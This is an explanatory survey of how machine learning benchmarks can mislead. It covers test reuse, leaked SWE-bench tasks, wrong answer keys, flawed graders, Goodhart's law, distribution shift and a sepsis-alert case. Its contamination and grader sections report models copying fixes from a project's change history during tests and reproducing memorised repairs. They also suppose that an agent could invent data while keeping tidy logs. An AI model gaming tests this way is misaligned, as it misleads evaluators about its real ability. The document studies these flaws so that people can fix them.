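The total cost of the errors may also be more than the number of errors times the cost of one. If the depot can redirect 500 letters a day and 5,000 misread ones arrive on the same morning, the last of them delays everybody else's mail and costs far more than 50 cents. A single failure might even end the service, and then no later savings can make up for it.

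Finally, the buyer may not know the consequences of a model's errors, or the benchmark may not reflect them. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that policymakers can use WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts, to choose a forecasting model only if its scores reflect the consequences of the decisions they will base on the forecasts. A model could have the lowest average temperature error and still be a poor choice for a government that mainly needs flood warnings.

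### Thousands of tries at one test

Machine learning researchers openly break the rule that a model must be independent of its test data. They publish their test sets online, and the popular ones have been used in tens of thousands of evaluations. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows how badly this could go by scoring k of the coin-tossing filters from the previous section on the test set, discarding those that got half or fewer right, and letting the rest vote on each email. On 1,000 test emails, the vote will get about 57 percent right with k = 100 and more than 70 percent with k = 1,000, but on new mail it will get 50 percent either way. In general, the gap between the test score and accuracy on new data grows like √(k/n), where n is the number of test cases, so a benchmark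 could become worthless once the number of attempts approached the number of questions.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, and found little evidence that repeated use of a test set had led to substantial overfitting. During a Kaggle contest, entrants can check their progress repeatedly against one hidden test set, which determines a public ranking. The organisers use a second test set only once, to determine the winner. If the entrants had fitted their models to the first set, their scores should have fallen on the second.

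One partial explanation is that real models resemble each other far more than coin tosses do. A better model usually gets right nearly everything a worse one did, plus some harder cases, so 1,000 submissions amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts.

The other explanation is that researchers mostly publish a result only if it beats the previous best by a noticeable amount. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm called the Ladder, which announces a new score only when it improves on the record by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old record. With a margin of one percentage point, the Ladder can announce at most about 100 improvements however many models people submit, because the error can't fall below zero. The entrants therefore learn very little about the test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* regards the two explanations as incomplete.

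### Rankings that carry over and scores that don't

Hardt, who has since published the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In the Max Planck Institute essay, he proposes that they worked because researchers used them to rank models. The order of models on one dataset tends to carry over to others, but their scores do not, even between similar datasets.

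Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, provided some of the strongest evidence. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection, and two of the authors played the part of the student labellers. For ImageNet they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same online labour market to check them. Then they ran existing models on both versions:

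| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
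| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error was only about one point either way, so it can't explain the drop. The models' ranking barely changed, and those that swapped places at the top of the ImageNet ranking were a few tenths of a point apart.

The obvious suspect was test-set reuse, and Recht and colleagues had a way to check. Later models had had more time to adapt to the old images, so if reuse were to blame, each point that researchers had gained on the old test should have been worth less than a point on the new one. Instead the scores followed these lines:

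CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

An improvement from 90 to 95 percent on the old CIFAR-10 test typically corresponded to an improvement from about 79 to 88 percent on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. Small decisions about which photographs to keep had unintentionally changed the scores by as much as about five years of research had.

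Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, instead made a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible. It matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but shares none of its classes, and its images come from a web crawl. A program assigned the labels by matching captions to dictionary definitions, and nobody checked them. The researchers trained nine well-known image classifier designs from 2012 to 2022 from scratch on the new data, allowing the same amount of tuning for each. They fixed these rules in advance so that they couldn't nudge the designs towards the ranking they expected.

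The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was lower, about 40 to 60 percent compared with 57 to 85 percent, but on both datasets the best design got about one and a half times as many images right as the worst.

This is impressive, but nine famous designs from a decade of rapid progress are easier to rank consistently than nine close competitors. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones scored too close together to rank. They also cite Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who found that ImageNet results correlated strongly with results on other image datasets, but that the ranking did not replicate cleanly on some smaller, older ones. *Datasets* mentions a benchmark ranking that misled the field for years. Support vector machines, an older kind of model, did about as well as neural networks on the digit recognition tests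 of the 1990s, which was one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks.

Models can be ranked correctly even when label errors make their scores wrong. If a tenth of the labels in a spam test are wrong at random, a filter that is right 95 percent of the time will score 86 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time will score 82 percent. Both scores are too low, but the better filter still ranks first. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per case rather than pay several people to agree on each.

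Someone choosing between two models needs to know only which is better. *Datasets* describes practitioners as leaving this choice to the leaderboard by picking a high-ranking design and training it on their own data. *Certification*, or deciding whether a model is good enough for a particular use, requires the score itself. Under a rule that an image classifier must be at least 80 percent accurate before a company may use it, PNASNet would pass on the original ImageNet test and fail by almost eight points on the rebuilt one, though it beats ResNet-152 on both. The lines above don't solve this problem, because they differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nobody knows the line for a new dataset before testing models on it. Even the best model can fall short of an absolute standard, as the Stanford Research Institute team recognised when it had the best reader of Highleyman's characters and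 judged it impractical.

### Language models and the choice of tests

Hardt doubts that the rankings of language models are as stable as those of image classifiers. On ImageNet everybody trained on the same images, but developers of language models train on huge collections of web text whose contents outsiders usually don't know. A model may do well on a law test because it is generally more capable or because its training included more practice material for law exams. Hardt's essay compares the second case to a weaker student who crammed for an exam. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This makes the comparison of the underlying models fairer, but most customers will use a model as released, with whatever exam practice its training included.

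The other difficulty is that a suite has to merge the results of many tests into one ranking. Hardt compares the tests to voters and the models to candidates, and draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, which shows that no method of combining rankings is perfect. Suppose that model A comes first and model B second in law and coding, and that B comes first and A second in arithmetic. If the suite averages their positions, A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models then join, and they come last in law and coding but finish between B and A in arithmetic, A drops to fourth in arithmetic and its average becomes 2. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed. The more varied the tests are, the more sensitive the overall ranking becomes to irrelevant changes like this one.

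Averaging scores instead of positions avoids this problem, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. But the result still depends on which tests are in the suite. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) raised this objection before the current generation of language models. It took the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, which has eight tasks, and recalculated the averages for each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. These selections produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes, counting order.

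These models were mostly variants of one basic design, so many of the gaps between them were probably small, and some of the reshuffling may be sampling error. Gaps are also usually small at the top of a leaderboard, where choosing between models is hardest. Dehghani and colleagues also object to averaging itself, because it favours all-rounders. A model that is excellent at one task and poor at the other seven will finish near the bottom, even if a particular customer needs only that one task.

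## Faults in the test: leaked questions, wrong answer keys and differing setups

The margins of error on a test score account for chance in which questions ended up on the test. Relying on them means assuming that the model hadn't seen the questions before, that the answer key was right, and that anyone comparing two scores knows how each team ran the test. When one of these assumptions fails, a score can be far from the model's expected performance, even on the population of questions the test was drawn from. Adding more questions of the same kind narrows the margin of error without correcting the score.

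### Leaked questions

*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers have got into a model's training data, so the test is no longer independent of the model. Language models are especially prone to it because their developers train them on huge amounts of public text and code, which are also the source of many benchmarks. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Each task gives the model a reported fault and the code as it stood at the time. The model succeeds if its repair passes hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own repair. Anyone can read the original reports and repairs on the web.

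In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and published the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely cited scores on it when announcing new models. OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leaks as one of two reasons. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or word-for-word details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier.

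The effect on a score depends on how many questions leaked and how much the leak helps. If a model solves a share a of the tasks it hasn't seen and a share b of those it has, and a fraction c of the test has leaked, then

score = (1 − c) × a + c × b

A model that solves 60 percent of new tasks and 90 percent of tasks it has seen will score 66 percent if a fifth of the test has leaked. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it did not quantify the difference. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in which score inflation grew with both contamination and model size. It also cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaks in about half.

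An agent can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. After Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with a different test, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. This kind of leak is easy to stop. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group deletes every change made after the original fault report and cuts off the model's network access.

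### Who sees the questions

Keeping the test questions secret prevents most leaks, but this is hard when the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, secret too. Outsiders normally use such a model through the developer's servers, so they have to send the developer the questions and trust it not to keep them. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the weights, which are usually among its most valuable secrets.

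One solution is to give both the test data and the models to a neutral party. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers submit datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests without showing developers the data. The data providers receive the models' results, and the public gets a leaderboard with uncertainty measures. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. At launch, NIST had results from only one model.

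In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot designed to work without a neutral party. It uses a *secure enclave*, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. The chips also issue a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. The developer and the evaluator both check this fingerprint before they send anything, and each approves the other's code. They may black out secret passages, but the hidden code can call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The developer then loads its model, the evaluator loads its questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

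The nonprofit evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way with safety prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model's responses.

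The secrecy depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding, and in the pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, and that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted this. Users of AITE have to trust NIST instead, which may be easier because NIST has no model in the test.

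Neither arrangement can make a public benchmark secret again, or stop a developer from training a model on questions very similar to the hidden ones. A withheld test can also have wrong answers, and secrecy makes these harder to find. Outsiders discovered many of the errors described below because they could read the tasks. Even a sound, secret test measures performance only on its own material, and NIST's *FAQs* warn people not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

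### Right answers marked wrong

In the benchmark tau-bench, an AI agent handles customer service requests by talking to a simulated customer, looking things up in a database and making changes such as cancelling a booking. Researchers at Amazon found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If correct work were marked wrong on all 24 tasks, a perfect agent would score 52 percent.

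*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an error of this kind in the successor, tau2-bench. A customer asks an agent to cancel two reservations and add up the cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent makes every database change correctly and answers $708, the total for the remaining flights, which cost $402 and $306. It fails the task because the answer key requires the number 1628 in the reply, a total that wrongly includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel.

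For their study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors and compared the results with those on all 50. Accuracy rose significantly across the agents tested, and so did *calibration*, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. A wrong answer key makes an agent that correctly answers $708 with 95 percent confidence look overconfident. Consistency between repeated runs did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same right answer five times, and is marked wrong each time by a faulty key, is already perfectly consistent.

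Some of the rise in accuracy may be because the 26 clean tasks are easier than the other 24 would be with correct keys, since complicated tasks are probably more likely to have errors in their answer keys. Removing tasks also makes a test less precise. At a score of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 15 points either way with 26 tasks, compared with 11 points with 50.

Faulty grading was OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers audited the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark, more than the 5 to 10 percent error rate Epoch AI had estimated. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that were too narrow. One required a function called "get_annotation", but the task description didn't mention that name. Other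 tasks had tests for repairs that weren't in the description. In one of these, the tests covered three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one.

These flaws make leaks more valuable, because a model that has memorised the original repair can supply an arbitrary name that a programmer who has never seen it would have little chance of guessing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter needed to pass and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, though the task didn't ask for it. By early 2026 the best score on the benchmark was 80.9 percent. If the 82 flawed tasks were truly impossible without inside knowledge, any score above 83.6 percent would be a sign of memorisation.

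On July 8, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. The best models had still scored 80.3 percent, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. They probably passed some of these by copying. Others had tests so thin that incomplete repairs could pass, a fault the engineers found in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

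Auditors can easily miss errors in the model's favour. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed. For tau-bench, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an automated check in which a language model compares an agent's actions with the airline's policy and the answer key, but only if the agent failed. Such checks can find right answers marked wrong but miss wrong answers marked right, so correcting the errors they find can only raise scores. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, which could find both kinds of error. The most common fault it found was tests that were too lenient. In one task, both tests of a feature for registering without an email address supplied an email address.

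### What 95 percent means when 5 percent of the key is wrong

The spam filter from earlier scored 950 out of 1,000 on the test emails. If 50 of the 1,000 labels in the answer key are wrong, the number it actually got right depends on how often it agreed with those wrong labels.

Let x be the number of wrong labels that the filter agreed with. It also agreed with 950 − x correct labels, and it was right on those emails. On the other 50 − x emails with wrong labels it disagreed with the key, and since there are only two possible labels, it was right on those too. The total is

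(950 − x) + (50 − x) = 1,000 − 2x

Since x can be anything from 0 to 50, the filter's true accuracy on these emails can be anywhere from 90 to 100 percent. If x is 0, all 50 of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key. If x is 50, it makes 100 mistakes, twice as many as were counted. The statistical margin of 1.35 points doesn't account for errors in the key, and testing on 100,000 emails with the same error rate wouldn't narrow the range.

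Wrong labels also make comparisons between top scores unreliable. A second filter that gets 970 on the same test must have agreed with at least 20 wrong labels, because only 950 are correct, so its true accuracy is at most 98 percent. The first filter could be perfect and still rank below it. A filter that scored 100 percent would have agreed with all 50 wrong labels, so its true accuracy would be exactly 95 percent.

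As in the previous section, the better filter still tends to come first if the labelling errors are random. But the people who labelled the test emails often labelled the training emails too. If they habitually marked newsletters as spam, a filter can learn to do the same and score higher for it.

The engineers can narrow the range by rechecking the 50 emails on which the first filter and the key disagree, which might take an hour. That will show how many of the apparent mistakes are real. They also need to recheck a random sample of the other 950, because otherwise they will correct the key only where doing so raises their filter's score.

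### Marking the paperwork

Some automatic graders check the wrong thing. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to download trade records page by page, cope with failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. The original grader checked things such as whether the number of records matched the number the agent reported, but it never compared the records with the correct ones. The correct list and a list of invented records both scored 0.987 out of 1, and an empty file with tidy documentation scored 0.648.

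The software around the model was a problem as well as the grader. It retried failed requests, moved through the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, which left the model with almost nothing to do. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

Correcting the grader alone left seven models tied, because the software was still doing the task for them. Zhang and colleagues had to make the models do the task themselves and check the models' records against the correct ones. The scores of eight models then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

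### One model, several scores

A benchmark score measures a model together with its setup, because the surrounding software strongly affects the result. Zhang and colleagues write the score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c is the software around it and j is the grader. A leaderboard usually fixes c and j, and readers attribute differences in S to the models. Zhang and colleagues ran tau-bench with each of the four setups that come with it. One model's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by as much as 0.267 between setups, and the ranking of the models changed too.

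Suppose a model scores 100 percent on a reasoning test with a setup adapted to it and 70 percent with a standard one. Both scores are correct. The standard setup makes it easier to compare the model with its competitors, while the adapted one better shows what the model can do with suitable software. If an announcement gives only "the model's score", readers can't tell which of the two it is.

A setup includes many small decisions. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI specifies the wording of the instructions, the tools for running commands and editing files, and a limit of two million new tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task. It also tells the model not to alter the project's tests, because otherwise a model can reorganise the code sensibly and still fail because it renamed a function. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its software and raised its limits, and scores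 improved significantly. Plotting old and new scores together could have made the upgrade look like progress in the models, so Epoch AI retested key models and by default shows only results from the new version.

Even the list of questions can vary. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. These omissions usually matter little. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks would move one model's score from 59.9 to 59.8 percent.

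Evaluators can deal with most of this by publishing the whole setup with the score and comparing models only under the same setup, or under several setups. Buyers need a score for the setup they will use.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government uses them to control the economy. People now apply this observation, known as *Goodhart's law*, to any measure that becomes a target. In machine learning, a benchmark score may be a good guide to ability until developers start choosing and changing their models to raise it.

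Part of the effect is luck, as with the best of the 100 coin-tossing filters earlier. If the true accuracies of the candidates follow a bell curve with variance T, and the chance errors in their scores follow another with variance E, then on average

true lead = observed lead × T / (T + E)

where a lead is the distance above the average candidate. If T and E are equal, a model that scores four points above average is really about two points above. If the candidates are so similar that T is only a quarter of E, its real lead is less than one point. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result.

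A model chosen for a lucky score will probably score lower on new questions. But new questions won't reveal a fault that the new test shares with the old one. If the labels in a spam test wrongly count newsletters as spam, a filter that has learned the same mistake will beat a perfect filter on that test and on every later test by the same labellers. Similarly, a developer who trained an agent to score well with ComtradeBench's original grader could easily end up with an agent that makes up its data but keeps excellent logs.

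A score drifts further from ability when developers can easily raise it without improving the model. The Kaggle contests in the previous section showed little sign of this problem, even though entrants tried many models on the same hidden test. But those entrants couldn't read the answers, whereas the solutions to SWE-bench Verified were on the web, and OpenAI concluded that gains on it increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to in training. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping a separate test set for the final model and disclosing how many versions they tried. They will have less choice about disclosure on AITE, because NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation that submitted it.

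## Whether the test resembles the use

Suppose that none of the spam filter's test emails leaked, that the answer key is right, and that the engineers have published their setup. They can then claim that the filter gets about 95 percent of such emails right. The owner of a mail system wants to conclude something further, perhaps that the filter will keep advertisements out of staff inboxes next year without losing customers' letters. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this step as

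M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a list of assumptions, I is the inference someone wants to draw, and ∧ means "and". The measurement and the assumptions together have to imply the conclusion, as in a logical argument. Borrowing a procedure from educational testing, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Construct validity in this sense belongs to the conclusion and not to the benchmark, so the same score can support a modest claim and fail to support an ambitious one.

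Anyone who relies on a test to choose a model has to assume at least that the test measures the right task and that its cases resemble those in use. Either assumption can be false when the other is true. An office that mainly wants to stop fraud learns little from a test of whether emails are advertisements, even if every test email came from its own inbox. A test of fraud detection measures the right task, but if all its emails came from a bank, they are the wrong cases for that office.

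### The right task

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers about faults in machine learning evaluation. They distinguish a task, described in words, from a learning problem, made up of a dataset and a scoring rule. For example, "image classification" is a task, and ImageNet with its scoring rule is one of many learning problems that could represent it.

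ImageNet is an odd proxy for practical image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and that each photograph has only one official label, though about a fifth could reasonably have several. The competition's organisers allowed for this by accepting an answer if the official label was among a model's five guesses. A model shown a miniature schnauzer therefore gets full marks for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no marks, even if the dog is sitting in a street. Someone who wanted a program to describe photographs would probably prefer the second model.

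A scoring rule can also favour answers that nobody wants. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time. Otherwise the forecast is off by 40 for each town, a total squared error of 3,200, so the average total is 1,600. A forecaster who predicts 20 millimetres for both towns always has a total of 800, which is half as much error for a forecast that can't come true. GraphCast, the first machine learning model to beat the leading conventional system on several WeatherBench measures, often produces blurred forecasts of this kind for later days, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka.

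### Easy cases and hard cases

Now suppose that the task is right and only the mix of cases changes, as with the spam filter in two different offices. A model is right on 99 percent of easy cases and 60 percent of hard ones. If 10 percent of the test cases are hard, it scores

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

If half the cases in use are hard, its expected performance there is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.795

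The 15.6-point gap equals the change in the share of hard cases (0.4) times the difference in accuracy between easy and hard cases (0.39). Researchers call a difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution *distribution shift*.

An evaluator who knows the accuracy on each kind of case, and how often each kind occurs in use, can correct the score by reweighting the average. This works only if someone has sorted the test cases into easy and hard, and if the hard cases in use are hard in the same way as those in the test.

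Without that information, mathematics still gives a limit on the gap. The *total variation distance* between a test population P and a deployment population Q is the largest difference between them in the share of any kind of case:

D(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here A is any set of cases, and P(A) is the share of P that falls in it. (A case includes its correct answer, so a change in what people count as spam adds to the distance too.) If scores run from 0 to 1, then

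|expected performance on P − expected performance on Q| ≤ D(P, Q)

To get from P to Q, we replace a fraction D of the cases. At worst, the model got full marks on the cases we remove and gets none on those we add, so its performance falls by D. In the example, D is 0.4 if the easy cases are alike in both populations and the hard cases are too. The bound therefore allows performance to fall from 95.1 percent to 55.1 percent, though the actual fall is less than half as large.

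Engineers can seldom use this bound. Before release they have no sample of Q, and a sample wouldn't help much. Two samples of 1,000 emails from the same office will share almost no emails, so a simple comparison would put the distance close to 1 when it is really 0. The distance also counts irrelevant differences in full. If all the test emails are from 2025 and all the new ones are from 2026, the date separates them perfectly, so D is 1 and the bound allows performance to fall to zero, even if the filter ignores dates.

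### How populations change

Grote and colleagues observe that learning theory gives no guarantees once the distribution changes, and describe several ways it can change. Some changes happen regardless of the model. For example, as the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many early symptoms became less useful for predicting who had the disease.

The event that makes people need a model can also change its inputs. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) discusses programs that find damaged buildings after earthquakes, storms and floods. A disaster changes how the buildings in a region look, and nobody knows beforehand which satellite will be available or whether anyone will have an image from before the event. A test made of matched before-and-after images from one kind of satellite leaves out much of this variation.

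Using a model can also cause a shift, an effect researchers call *performativity*. Once a spam filter blocks emails that offer a free prize, advertisers stop using those words. The better the filter works, the sooner new emails stop resembling last year's. Grote and colleagues give the examples of financial models that shape markets and epidemic forecasts that lead governments to change their policies.

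In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test but not in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks record a doctor's judgment, which is sometimes based on information missing from the photograph, so a model can score higher by using them. But a clinic would use the model to help make that judgment, before a doctor has marked the spot. Testing on more photographs from the same source would confirm the high score, so evaluators need photographs without ink to expose the shortcut.

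### Fifty models with the same score

The ink marks improve the test score, so training favours models that use them. D'Amour and colleagues are more interested in features that don't affect the score. Many models can do equally well on the test while differing in these features, and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. The researchers call this *underspecification*. By analogy, suppose a test checks only that two numbers add up to 10. Both 5 + 5 and 9 + 1 pass, but a user who needs the difference between the numbers will get 0 from the first pair and 8 from the second.

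D'Amour and colleagues looked for the problem in real systems by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the random elements of training, such as the model's starting values. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, that shared their early training and differed only in the random elements of the last stage. They then tested all the copies on heavily degraded versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the copies' average accuracy and, after the semicolon, the standard deviation between them in percentage points.

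| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9%; 0.1 | 86.2%; 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7%; 2.4 | 55.5%; 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1%; 0.8 | 46.2%; 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0%; 0.7 | 51.5%; 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7%; 0.3 | 72.3%; 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9%; 0.2 | 52.0%; 0.5 |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet copies are about half a percentage point apart on ordinary images and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted how well it would do on degraded ones. Two copies typically gave different answers on 16 percent of the ordinary images and 51 percent of the unfamiliar images in ObjectNet.

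The copies' accuracies differed most on images with severe, artificial damage. They varied much less on ObjectNet, which is closer to what a user might photograph, and the BiT copies' ordinary scores were moderately correlated with their ObjectNet scores. Underspecification may therefore be less of a problem for someone concerned only with mild changes than the results on pixelated images suggest.

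D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system. They made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the new camera's smaller test set (287 images, compared with 3,712) didn't seem to explain the difference. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could get either copy, and couldn't tell from the standard test which one it had.

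The remedy is a *stress test*, in which evaluators check a particular requirement directly, for instance with images from the new camera. They can only check requirements they have thought of. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that meeting such requirements need not lower the ordinary score, since some of the models that score equally well may already meet them.

### When scores rise together

The same table also supports a more optimistic view of benchmarks. BiT beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ordinary images and by 12 to 42 points on each of the other tests. Recht and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with each extra point on the old test corresponding to more than a point on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues reported strong correlations between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data for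 many models and kinds of shift. If this pattern holds for a new use, the model with the better test score will usually be the better choice, even though that score won't match its accuracy in the new use.

The pattern has exceptions. John Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The pattern is also of little use for comparing models with nearly equal scores, such as the 50 copies of ResNet-50. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, when experts gave ImageNet photographs all the labels that fitted, the models stayed in order but the gaps between them shrank. Cioppa and colleagues are more pessimistic about rankings, citing a study of computer vision methods which concluded that predicting the ranking in a new domain is "far from being an easy or solved problem".

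All of these results also come from new cases of the same task, so they are not evidence that a test uses the right task.

### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the patient's organs. Doctors can treat it much better if they recognise it early. Fifty-six percent of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which developed a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the risk is high. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built and validated the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

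Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital from 2018 and 2019. A summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute gives the results. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 admissions, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 percent, even though it sent alerts for 18 percent of all patients. The AUC was 0.63. A patient flagged by the model had a 12 percent chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

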